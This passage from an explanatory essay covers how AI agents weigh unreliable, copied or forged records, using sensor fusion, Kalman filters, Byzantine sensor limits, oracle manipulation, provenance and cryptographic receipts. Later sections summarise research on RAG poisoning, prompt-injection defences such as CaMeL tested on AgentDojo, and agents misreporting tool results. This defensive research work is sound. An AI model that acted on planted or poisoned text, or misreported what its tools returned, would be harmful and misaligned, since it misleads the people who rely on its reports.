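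They also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. Estimated drug use in two neighbourhoods justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the one with more drug use, but the model ended up sending 100% there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the software discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The remaining records reflect crime rates rather than where the patrols went. In simulations, this brought the split of patrols close to the right one. The correction assumes that officers who visit an area discover crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail otherwise. It also requires some visits to every area, since an area without patrols has no records.

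### Summaries that return as evidence

Agents also write records. The vaccine agent might note that a clinic's stock is "probably fine, not checked". A later summary shortens this to "fine", and the next agent treats it as a finding. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns of summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified".

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) measured this effect in the clinical notes from 300 hospital admissions. They had one language model add notes summarising the earlier ones. Other models then read the records and described each patient's stay. Their descriptions were modestly but consistently worse than when the added text was copied from human notes. Having a model reword the copied notes made almost no difference, so the cause was the content of the summaries rather than the model's wording.

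In a second experiment, the writing model added a diagnosis to an existing note as an unconfirmed possibility. The main reading model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The reading model still described the diagnosis as only a possibility, but standard quality measures did not detect the addition. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged that 14 of the added diagnoses lacked support. Seven of those reached the final text, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to needless tests or a change in treatment. Five other models repeated the additions in 2.5% to 31.2% of cases, and the two models that wrote the most accurate descriptions repeated the most additions. The experiment inserted the diagnoses artificially into records from before language models, so it does not show how often this happens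 in hospitals now.

Agents' own memories can deteriorate in a similar way. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 19 puzzles that it could solve without memory. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise those lessons after each puzzle. With the revised lessons, the model solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. Lessons written in a single pass over all the solutions did not cause this drop, so the repeated rewriting was responsible. Newer models' memories also deteriorated on a related test. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, reached 80% with it and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then to 48%, which was still better than without memory.

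The two kinds of feedback can also combine. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes "error reproduction", in which a mistaken rule in an agent's memory shapes its actions, and the agent later derives the same rule again from the records of those actions. Deleting the rule may not be enough, because the records it shaped remain. In the paper's experiments, a design that keeps the records of what happened but discards the rules after each task had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and test. Keeping the original records and marking which entries an agent derived from them at least lets a later reader check a summary against its source.

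On the web, the loop runs through published articles. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, ran 1,528 simulations in which a model answered a question from web sources, turned its answer into an article and then found that article among its sources. In 79.6% of the simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment with questions that compare products or places, the share of questions on which all ten answers named the same items rose from 3% to 23% after the researchers had replaced only one source. The simulations added no new human-written articles, which might slow the process on the real web. An answer that never varies can also still be right. But ChatGPT already cites AI-generated sources, which such a loop needs. Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, ran a detection program on the sources that ChatGPT cited for their questions.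 It labelled 38.9% as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

### Would more data cure the problem?

Meng's identity implies that selection error disappears as f, the fraction of the population recorded, approaches 1. If ρ stays at 0.05, going from 10% of the children to 50% cuts the error from 0.15 to 0.05 standard deviations. Half a million records are then about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

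But ρ need not stay the same. Suppose the clinics collect five times as many records in the same way. The records now cover 57.5% of the vaccinated children and 42.5% of the others. They still show 57.5% vaccinated, and the error is still 7.5 points, because ρ has risen to 0.15. More records reduce the selection error only if they come disproportionately from the children the earlier records missed. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) similarly argues that adding data is a highly inefficient way to fix sampling faults in data that nobody set out to collect systematically.

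More text does not help if a model wrote all of it. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical text, then trained new ones only on the previous models' output. Unlike rereading a summary, this changes the model itself. After four rounds, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the sampled radiology reports. Producing more synthetic text did not prevent the loss, but mixing in real records and also filtering for quality preserved much of the variety.

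### What each remedy assumes

If rural clinics report half as often as urban ones, the agent can count each rural report twice. This assumes that the rural clinics that reported resemble those that did not. The Household Pulse survey's results were far off even after careful weighting. Weighting also cannot represent a group that has no records.

A second approach is to model why records are missing. Suppose 5% of the temperatures in a log are out of range, and the agent suspects that staff are less likely to write those down. If staff log an out-of-range temperature half as often as a normal one, the true share is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.95), or 9.5%. If they log it a fifth as often, the share is 21%. The log fits both assumptions equally well, so the agent has to get the ratio from another source. Meng suggests taking plausible values of ρ from similar, earlier studies in which the truth later became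 known, and seeing how much the answer changes. This gives the overseer a credible range, provided the earlier cases were similar.

The third remedy is for the agent to choose a small random sample of refrigerators and ask someone to measure each one. How many it needs depends on the decision, but 400 would give a typical error of 0.05 standard deviations, a third of the error in the 100,000 records above. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. The sample can also provide the outside figure needed to estimate ρ for the larger set.

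A random sample depends on staff reaching the selected refrigerators and measuring them correctly. If the most remote clinics do not answer, selection bias returns, and replacing them with clinics that are easier to reach makes the bias harder to notice. The sample also estimates only how many refrigerators are failing, so the agent still does not know which of the unsampled ones are.

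## Combining several sources, and the errors they share

For a refrigerator outside the sample, the agent may still have several records, such as the nurse's entry, a data logger's file and a reading from a second thermometer. Sensor fusion combines such measurements or reports into one estimate. The mathematics is simple when the sources' errors are independent, but errors in records often are not.

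### Weighting each reading by its precision

Suppose the nurse's thermometer shows 7.6 °C with a standard uncertainty of 0.4 °C, and the logger shows 7.0 °C with 0.2 °C. The agent gives the first reading a weight w and the second 1 − w. If the errors are independent, the variance of the result is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²,

which is smallest when w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). That amounts to weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance. Here the inverses are 6.25 and 25, so the estimate is 7.12 °C. Its variance is 1/(6.25 + 25) = 0.032, a standard uncertainty of 0.18 °C, which is slightly better than the logger alone.

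The formula for the uncertainty does not use the readings. If the logger had shown 3.0 °C, the agent would have calculated 3.9 °C and still claimed an uncertainty of 0.18 °C, although two such thermometers should almost never differ by 4.6 °C. The agent therefore has to check that the readings are compatible before averaging them.

### The Kalman filter and its test for surprise

The Kalman filter extends this weighting to a quantity that changes over time. It is the belief update from the first section in the special case where changes are linear and all errors are normally distributed. A best estimate m and a variance P then describe the whole belief. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call the filter a workhorse of sensor fusion.

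For a refrigerator that should stay at the same temperature, the filter repeats two steps. The *predict* step keeps m and adds a variance Q for whatever may have changed since the last reading, so P⁻ = P + Q. The *update* step takes a new reading z with variance R and computes

K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R),  m′ = m + K(z − m),  P′ = (1 − K)P⁻.

The gain K is the inverse-variance weight of the new reading. Suppose the estimate is 5.0 °C with variance P = 0.04, which grows by Q = 0.05 per hour, and the reading has error variance R = 0.16. An hour later, the estimate's variance before the new reading, P⁻, is 0.09, so K is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36. A reading of 5.8 °C then moves the estimate to 5.3 °C, with a standard uncertainty of 0.24 °C.

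The difference z − m, called the innovation, should have variance P⁻ + R, here 0.25. If the model is right, the ratio (z − m)²/(P⁻ + R) exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For a reading of 5.8 °C the ratio is 2.56, which is unremarkable. For 6.2 °C it is 5.76, so either the reading or the model is probably wrong.

Many tracking systems discard readings that fail this test. That makes sense for a radar echo from a passing bird, but it would be dangerous in a clinic. Suppose the refrigerator breaks down and settles at 12 °C. Each time the filter rejects a reading, it adds 0.05 to its variance, and it takes about 250 hours for the variance to grow large enough for the filter to accept 12 °C. The vaccine would be ruined long before then, so the agent should message the nurse when a reading is surprising. Discarding readings also distorts later checks of the filter. *Selection-Induced Contraction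 of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) proves that the innovations that pass such a test are systematically smaller than standard theory predicts, even when all the filter's assumptions hold.

When one sensor fails the test repeatedly, Gammelli and colleagues suggest raising its assumed noise variance, R, so that it counts for less. If the error looks like a constant offset, they add the offset to the list of unknowns and let the filter estimate it. The filter cannot do this with a single thermometer, because a refrigerator that is 1 °C too warm and a thermometer that reads 1 °C too high produce the same numbers. The test also misses a forger who changes the readings slowly enough, as residual tests miss one who changes them consistently.

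### Readings that arrive late

A filter should apply each reading as of when it was taken, which may be well before it arrives. Suppose a nurse counts forty doses on Monday evening, the clinic uses twelve on Tuesday, and the count reaches the agent on Wednesday. An agent that treats the count as Wednesday's will believe there are forty doses when there are twenty-eight.

Gammelli and colleagues describe a filter that keeps a short history of past estimates and readings. When a reading arrives late, the filter goes back to the time of the observation, adds the reading there, and recalculates everything since. In one of their examples, satellite positions reach a vehicle 300 milliseconds late, and a one-second history is enough to remove the jumps that late readings had caused in the estimated path. An agent that handles clinic reports might need several weeks of history. It can drop older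 readings or use them with a larger uncertainty. This method requires records to include the time of the observation, and many, such as those in the migrated stock database, do not.

### When the errors are shared

Suppose n thermometers each have an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The average of their readings has a variance made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

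[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding thermometers shrinks only the second term. The first, rσ², is the variance of the error that all the thermometers share, perhaps because one laboratory calibrated them against the same faulty standard. With σ = 0.4 °C, the standard error of the average is as follows.

| Thermometers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 °C | 0.40 °C | 0.40 °C |
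| 4 | 0.20 °C | 0.23 °C | 0.32 °C |
| 16 | 0.10 °C | 0.16 °C | 0.29 °C |
| 100 | 0.04 °C | 0.13 °C | 0.28 °C |

If the thermometers' errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, averaging more thermometers can't reduce the standard error below 0.28 °C. Four of them give the same precision as 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand give the same precision as just under two.

Accounting for shared errors can change an agent's decision. If four thermometers average 7.5 °C, an agent that assumes their errors are independent puts the chance that the refrigerator is above 8 °C at 0.6%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 5.7%, about nine times as high.

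The agent cannot find r by comparing the thermometers with one another. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)), which is 0.57 °C if the errors are independent and only 0.13 °C if r is 0.95. Close agreement could therefore mean that the thermometers are accurate or that they are all wrong by about the same amount. To find out which, somebody has to compare them with an independent channel, such as a thermometer that does not share their history.

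### Counting one observation several times

Copying is the extreme case, with r = 1. Suppose a clinic reports its stock count, and a district database and a national dashboard both copy that number. An agent that reads all three has only one observation, even though the entries match.

If a nurse then makes an independent recount of equal quality, the best estimate weights the two counts equally and has a variance of σ²/2. Three of the four entries come from the original count, so an agent that treats all four as independent gives that count three quarters of the weight. This raises the variance of its estimate to 0.625σ², but the agent calculates it as 0.25σ² and is therefore too confident.

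Copied information does more damage when it returns to its source, because the source can count it again as new evidence. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two robots that take turns sending each other their estimates. The receiver combines each estimate with its own as if the two were independent. If both robots start with independent estimates of variance 1, the inverse variances they calculate after each message are 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, because the receiver adds the sender's latest figure to its own. After ten messages, one robot calculates a variance of 1/144, although neither has measured anything new and the best achievable variance is still 1/2. Two language-model agents that keep reading each other's summaries could grow sure of a mistake in the same way.

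Such dependence is often hard to see. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists its usual causes among robots: shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations, common models of motion and relayed information. One remedy is for each source to pass on only what its own measurements have added. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, two drones tracking the same target do this, and a ground station adds up their contributions to get exactly the answer the raw data would have given. But the drones and the station have to agree on the estimate they all started from. Independent organisations that keep stock databases seldom have an agreed starting point, so the agent would first have to trace the entries to a common origin.

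### A cautious rule for unknown correlation

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a rule in 1997 for sources whose correlation nobody knows. Their *covariance intersection* combines estimates m₁ and m₂, with variances P₁ and P₂, as

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂,  m = P(ωm₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)m₂/P₂),

where ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make P small. The weights ω and 1 − ω sum to one, so the rule never counts more than one source's worth of information.

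The variance P does not understate the expected squared error of the combined estimate, however the two sources' errors are correlated. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the two estimates, the combined error is P(ωe₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)e₂/P₂). The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so the expected squared error is at most P²(ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂), which equals P and does not depend on the correlation. The proof does assume that P₁ and P₂ do not understate the expected squared errors of their own estimates.

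When two sources both report a variance of 1, covariance intersection also gives a variance of 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) notes that the rule "correctly refuses to claim a precision gain". If the variances differ, the combined variance P is smallest when all the weight goes to the source with the lower variance. For a single number such as a temperature, covariance intersection therefore amounts to using the thermometer with the lowest reported variance.

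The rule is more useful when sources are good at different things. Suppose one report of a ship's position has a variance of 1 km² north–south and 4 km² east–west, and another report has the reverse. With ω = 0.5, the rule (now with matrices in place of the variances) gives 1.6 km² in each direction, so the total falls from 5 to 3.2 km². If the reports were known to be independent, the total would fall to 1.6 km². The rule can be too cautious, and *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example in which its bound on the error is far too wide. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, consider the theory mature for the case where nothing is known about the correlation. Cases where the correlation is partly known, which are probably more common, remain an active research area.

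### When some of the sources lie

Averaging does not protect against a source that can report anything. If three thermometers read about 5 °C, whoever controls a fourth can set the average to any value. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) proposed a method in which each sensor reports a range that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of the ranges. The method therefore returns the interval from the lowest to the highest point that lies in at least n − f ranges.

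Suppose three working thermometers report 4.6–5.4 °C, 4.9–5.7 °C and 5.1–5.9 °C, and a faulty one reports 8.0–8.8 °C. Allowing for one faulty sensor (f = 1), the agent looks for points that at least three ranges share and gets 5.1–5.4 °C. If a clever forger makes the fourth thermometer report a more plausible 5.3–6.1 °C, the result widens to 5.1–5.7 °C, which is less precise but still contains the true temperature. As long as fewer than half the sensors are faulty, each end of the result lies inside at least one honest range, so a false reading cannot pull the result far from the true temperature.

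Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a computer proof checker to confirm that Marzullo's interval always contains the correct value. But Rushby prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because a tiny change in one reading can make Marzullo's interval change abruptly. With f = 1 and ranges of 4.0–5.0, 4.5–5.5 and 5.5–6.5, the result is 4.5–5.5. If the third range moves up by 0.01, the result shrinks to 4.5–5.0. Computers that set their clocks over the internet still use a modified version of Marzullo's method to reject bad time servers.

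### How many corrupted sensors are too many?

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out the maximum number of corrupted sensors that any method can tolerate when the sensors measure different parts of a changing system, in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) stated the condition more simply in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*. A system is *observable* if its sensors' readings over time determine its state. With up to s corrupted sensors, one can always recover the state if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2s sensors are removed.

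The number is 2s because an attacker who controls s sensors can create a tie. Suppose that without some group of 2s sensors, two states a and b would look the same. If half of the group reports what it would show in state a, and the other half what it would show in state b, then either state could be the real one, with s sensors giving false readings in each case. No algorithm can decide between them. When every sensor measures the same temperature, the condition means that there must be more than 2s sensors. Two thermometers are enough to detect that one reading is false, three are needed to tell which, and five are enough to find the right temperature when two readings are false.

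The number of corrupted sensors an agent can correct depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. Suppose a clinic has six thermometers, four in one refrigerator and two in another. Removing those two leaves no information about the second refrigerator, so the agent cannot correct even one corrupted sensor there. A sensor can also help determine a quantity it does not measure directly. For example, an agent that knows how ships move can work out a ship's speed from two readings of its position taken an hour apart.

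Fawzi and colleagues let the attacker report values of any size, but they assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed while the method runs, because taking over a new sensor takes time. Both papers also assume known, linear dynamics and noise-free honest sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) relaxes the assumption about noise. The limit of one third that computer scientists often quote applies to a different problem, the Byzantine generals. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (2015) explains that in this problem several decision-makers have to reach the same decision even though some of their inputs are deliberately deceptive.

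All these limits assume that somebody knows how many sensors can fail at once. If five thermometers send their readings through one gateway, anyone who takes over the gateway controls all five readings, so the agent should count the thermometers as one sensor.

### Price feeds for blockchain contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger maintained jointly by many computers. It cannot look up a market price, so it relies on a feed, called an oracle, to supply one. Many smart contracts lend money. The borrower deposits collateral, and the contract lends up to a fixed share of the collateral's value at the oracle's price. No court can make an anonymous borrower repay, so the lenders' safety depends on the collateral, and therefore on the price the oracle records.

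*From Means to Medians* (2025) describes an attacker who used a manipulated price to borrow and withdraw more than $116 million, then defaulted. It also cites the analysis firm Chainalysis, which counted 41 oracle manipulations in 2022 with total losses of $403.2 million.

Designers defend such feeds by combining prices. The median of five independent feeds stays within the range of the honest ones even if two are corrupted, in line with the 2s rule. But if three of the five copy their price from the same exchange, an attacker can corrupt the median by manipulating that exchange alone. Designers can also average prices over time, which makes a feed harder to manipulate but more often out of date. If an attacker pushes a price from $1 to $10 for one minute, a 30-minute average rises only to $1.30. But when the price really falls from $1 to $0.50, the same average still shows $0.75 after 15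 minutes. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) warns that such delays can postpone the sale of collateral during a crash and leave lenders with bad debts. It proposes instead using current prices from an exchange whose trading fees are high enough to make manipulation unprofitable.

Some lending markets don't use a price feed for coins that are supposed to keep a fixed value, and enter that value instead. This prevents short-lived market noise from triggering sales, and there is no feed to manipulate. But the entry also stays the same when the coin collapses. Suppose a coin falls to $0.50, and a contract that still values it at $1 lends 90% of that. Anyone can buy the coin for $0.50, borrow $0.90 against it and never repay. The lenders are left with a coin worth $0.50 in place of their $0.90.

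Li and Xu (2026), in *When the Peg Breaks*, found 15 events with such losses between August 2023 and August 2026. In each, lending markets kept pricing a coin above its market value. The losses totaled $686.8 million, and lenders who had never held the coin bore 66% of them. The largest loss, $256.4 million, came in November 2025, when the coin xUSD collapsed after a loss in the reserves of its issuer, Stream. People who had deposited money in markets that accepted xUSD as collateral bore $229.3 million of it.

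Even an accurate price would not always have been enough. Someone who creates coins with nothing behind them can borrow against those coins before the market price moves. An unauthorised creation of this kind led to the $195.3 million loss on the coin rsETH in April 2026. A lender would have needed to check whether the coins had backing, separately from their price.

### What carries over to documents and database entries

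An email has no standard deviation, and the labels "barracks" and "school" cannot be averaged. The agent can still combine such entries using Bayes' theorem if it knows how often each source is right, but errors the sources share do the same harm as they do in averaging.

In the earlier example, where the classifier labelled 95% of barracks correctly and mislabelled 5% of other buildings as barracks, a "barracks" label was right 28% of the time. A second such label from an independent source of the same quality multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 and raises the probability to 88%, and a third raises it to 99%. If the second and third labels are copies of the first, the probability is still 28%. An agent that missed the copying could recommend a strike on a building that is probably not a barracks.

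The figures of 95% and 5% would have to come from audits, but nobody has audited most documents. Without an audit, an agent can try several plausible error rates and see whether its decision changes. It can also follow the logic of covariance intersection and count all entries of unknown origin as one source, which would leave the probability here at 28%.

Limits on the number of corrupted sensors are harder to apply to records. A clinic has a fixed number of thermometers, and tampering with each takes some effort, so "at most one is corrupted" can be a reasonable assumption. On the open web, one person can publish a hundred pages in an afternoon. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, five planted texts were usually enough to mislead the question-answering systems, and a majority vote among pages would not have stopped a forger who planted more. A vote among the clinic, the courier and the manufacturer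 is safer if each looked at the vaccine or its documents separately.

Entries are also harder to weigh when agents' own summaries leave out doubt. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems for language-model agents save noisy observations as fact, so an agent cannot tell how much weight to give a stored entry relative to a later reading.

### Giving a language model an explicit belief

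*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a program separate from the language model to keep a probability for every possible state and update it by Bayes' theorem after each observation. The language model chooses the next action from these probabilities alone. It is not given the history of observations, because differences in wording can lead a model to act differently on two histories that justify the same belief.

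They tested the engine with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a classic puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other door earns 10. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one sound, opening a door loses 6.5 points on average. After two sounds that agree, the chance of being right is 97% and opening a door gains about 6.7 points on average, so listening a second time is worth the lost point.

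With the engine, GPT-4o listened 1.45 more times on average and chose the right door in 38 of 40 games. Without a record of its beliefs, it always opened a door at once and was right in 32. A version that kept a written summary of its beliefs did exactly the same, which suggests that explicit probabilities helped and a description in words did not. The advantage is uncertain because it amounts to six games, and when Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the engine on 25 games for another comparison, it was right in only 84%.

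The second test simulated an attack on a network of six computers, each of which might be vulnerable. The version with the written summary had the highest average score, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The simulation was also incomplete, since the computers' states never changed. The paper's abstract reports better results in both tests, along with six baselines, ten ablations (runs with one part removed or altered) and a replication on an open-weights model. But Chattopadhayay and Halder say later in the paper that their budget covered only two of the baselines and three of the ablations, and that they did not run the replication.

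The engine would give an overseer a useful list of probabilities to inspect at every step. It also flags any observation that is impossible under its model. But somebody has to supply that model, including the observation function O, which the vaccine agent cannot learn from its logs. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

The model must also represent any dependence between records. In the tiger puzzle, every sound is an independent observation. If the engine received one sound and two copies of it and treated all three as independent, its probability for the tiger's location would rise from 85% to 99.5%. The language model receives only the probabilities, so it could not detect that the three reports had identical wording.

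## Provenance: recording where an entry came from, and what that proves

An agent can avoid counting one report three times if every copy carries a note of what it was copied from. Such notes make up an entry's provenance, the documentation of where the entry came from and how people or programs changed or derived it. Provenance can show which observation an entry depends on, how old that observation is and whom to ask about it, but an entry with complete provenance can still be false.

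### Why-provenance and where-provenance

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for the result of a database query. The *why-provenance* of a row in the result is the set of stored rows that justify its being there. The *where-provenance* of a value is the place in the database that the query copied it from.

Suppose the vaccine agent asks for the telephone number of every clinic that has doses in stock and at least one in-range temperature reading from the weekend. The answer includes Clinic 7. The where-provenance of its number is one field in the contacts table. Its why-provenance is wider. A set W of stored rows is a *witness* for an answer t to a query Q if the query still returns t when it runs on W alone:

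t ∈ Q(W).

Each of the smallest witnesses here contains a contacts row, a stock row and one temperature reading. If the clinic has in-range readings for both Saturday and Sunday, there are two such witnesses, and the clinic would stay in the answer even if Saturday's reading were deleted.

If the number is wrong, its where-provenance identifies the field to correct. But if the clinic is in the answer only because somebody invented its temperatures, the number's where-provenance won't reveal that, because the query copied nothing from the temperature table. An agent about to act on the answer also needs the why-provenance.

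### The history of one stock figure

These definitions suit queries inside a database. Most records also pass through paper, spreadsheets and emails. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a more general model for these, called PROV, in 2013. It has *entities* (a tally sheet, a database entry), *activities* (counting, typing, copying) and *agents*, which in PROV means anyone or anything responsible for an activity, including a nurse. An activity uses some entities and generates others, so the links form a graph that a program can follow backwards.

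Suppose a national dashboard shows forty doses at Clinic 7, and the supplier's website also shows forty. The dashboard's history has three steps:

1. A nightly program generated the dashboard figure from an entry in the district database.
2. A clerk generated that entry on 3 November by typing in a figure from a paper tally sheet.
3. A nurse generated the tally sheet on 1 November by counting the vials.

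The supplier's figure came from a monthly email that an official at the district office wrote using the same database entry. A program finds the overlap by listing everything upstream of each figure and looking for items on both lists. The district entry, the tally sheet and the count are on both, so both figures come from one count. The graph also preserves the date of the count, which the agent would not learn from the date of the nightly copy.

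Finding a common origin is strong evidence that two sources can share an error, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that they are independent, because the graph contains only the links somebody recorded. For example, two thermometers may share a faulty calibration even though the database holds separate histories for them.

### What signatures, logs and content credentials establish

An entry's history is also a set of records, and a forger can invent the nurse's count behind a stock figure as easily as the figure itself. Cryptography can protect both the entry and its history, but it helps to separate four questions: who issued an entry, whether anyone has altered it, when it was issued, and whether it is true.

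A **digital signature** uses two keys: a secret key kept on the nurse's tablet and a public key published by the clinic network. To sign "Clinic 7, 40 doses", the tablet computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and combines it with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the text. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the secret key signed the entry and that it has not changed since. If three nurses share the tablet, the signature does not show which of them made the entry. It does not prove the date either, because the tablet can sign an entry dated 1 November in December.

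An outside time-stamping service can prove that an entry existed by a certain time. It receives the entry's hash, adds the current time and signs the two together. To show that nobody prepared the entry much earlier, the tablet can include in it a number that was unpredictable until recently, such as one of the random values that NIST publishes every minute. Together, the time stamp and the number narrow down when the entry was written, but they don't show when the nurse counted the vials, which may have been a month before.

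A **hash chain** protects the order and completeness of a log. Each new hash covers the new entry eᵢ and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing or deleting the fifth entry changes h₅ and every hash after it. Whoever runs the log could recalculate them all, so the chain is convincing only if outsiders keep copies of recent hashes. Public logs of website certificates arrange the hashes in a tree instead, so proving that an entry is among a million takes only about twenty hashes. An append-only log of this kind exposes deletions, which signatures alone do not, but it can't reveal that nobody took the weekend reading.

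**Content Credentials** apply these tools to images, video and other files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains the standard. A camera or editing program attaches a signed manifest containing a hash of the file, statements about how the file was made and edited, and links to the manifests of any earlier files used to make it. A photograph of a refrigerator's display could therefore reach the agent with the camera's signature and a list of later edits, but the temperature on the display might still be wrong.

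| Method | Who issued it | Unaltered | When | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Whoever had the key | Since signing | No | No |
| Outside time stamp | No | Since stamping | It existed by then | No |
| Hash chain with outside copies | No | Since an outsider's copy, including deletions | The order, and a latest date | No |
| Content Credentials | The certified device or program | Since signing | Only with a time stamp | No |

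Better cryptography would not change the last column, because these checks all take the text of the entry as input, and "40 doses" is the same text whether the refrigerator holds 40 doses or none. A signature can still be indirect evidence of truth. If auditors have found that a nurse's signed counts are right 98% of the time, the agent has good reason to believe the next one. That reason comes from the audits, and the signature only shows that the same nurse signed the new count.

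### Receipts for what an agent's tools returned

An agent can also misreport a record that it read. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's claims against signed receipts for its tool calls. When the language model requests a database query, a separate program, the runtime, runs it and writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the request and the result, the number of results, some key facts and the time. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model cannot read. The model tags each claim in its reply as tool output, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or a claim without evidence. A checking program then compares the tagged claims with the receipts. If the query returned forty doses and the agent reports sixty, the check fails.

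Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed replies in four languages and planted an error in 1,200 of them. The system caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean replies and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers caught 45% and took three to five seconds longer. The 91% may be slightly too high, because the six types of error were equally common in the test and their detection rates average 87%. Those rates ranged from 78.4% for invented web sources to 94.2% for invented tool calls.

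Real errors may also be rarer than the planted ones. If 5% of an agent's replies were wrong, the system would flag about 46 wrong replies and 38 correct ones in every thousand, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. The system also relies on tags from the model to tell inferences from facts, and models supplied them in only 85% to 92% of cases. It treats untagged replies as having no evidence, which is safe but makes the labels less useful.

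The same secret key creates and checks the receipts, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. This may be acceptable inside one clinic network, but the receipts would not convince an outside auditor. Digital signatures would solve this with a little more overhead.

Basu states that a tool can return wrong data with a valid receipt. This can easily happen when an agent claims that nothing was found. For example, an agent might report that no refrigerator was out of range over the weekend, with a receipt confirming that the query returned no rows. But the query would also have returned no rows if the staff had taken no readings.

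Zero-knowledge proofs, the alternative in Basu's title, can establish that a particular model computed a particular output. They take minutes per query, and they don't establish that the output is true, because a model can run correctly and still produce a false statement.

### Following data through an agent's steps

Receipts cover single tool calls, but an overseer may want the whole path from a sensor reading to an order. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza et al., 2025) extends the W3C model to record that path. It represents tool calls and language model calls as activities, and prompts and replies as entities. Souza and colleagues demonstrated it on a workflow that ran across local devices, cloud services and a supercomputer. Queries of the resulting graph could trace an AI agent's decision back to its inputs and forward to the later steps it influenced. The demonstration didn't measure whether people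 who have the graph catch more mistakes.

It is usually harder to tell which entries affected a language model's action than which affected an ordinary program's. If the vaccine agent has 200 entries in its context when it orders sixty doses, the graph links the order to all 200 without showing which ones made a difference. Asking the model to name them produces another claim that somebody has to check.

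Security researchers use the same links more narrowly, to stop untrusted data from steering an agent. Each piece of data gets a label, say 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, and anything derived from several pieces gets the lowest of their labels. Before an important action, such as releasing a batch of vaccine, software checks the label and blocks the action if it is 0. Applied simply, the rule soon stops all useful work, because one supplier's email in the context makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted.

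Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, reduce this problem in much the same way as CaMeL, the prompt-injection defence described earlier. The main model gets only a name for the stored email, while a separate model reads the email and returns answers in a restricted form, such as yes or no. In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, this design let agents complete a wider range of tasks under the security rules.

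CaMeL tags every value with its source and with who may receive it. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. These are moderate drawbacks for a defense that blocks a whole class of attacks. But a source tag shows only who could have written an entry. Most policies would therefore have accepted the outdated label on the school in Minab, because it came from an official military database.

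### How organisations lose the trail

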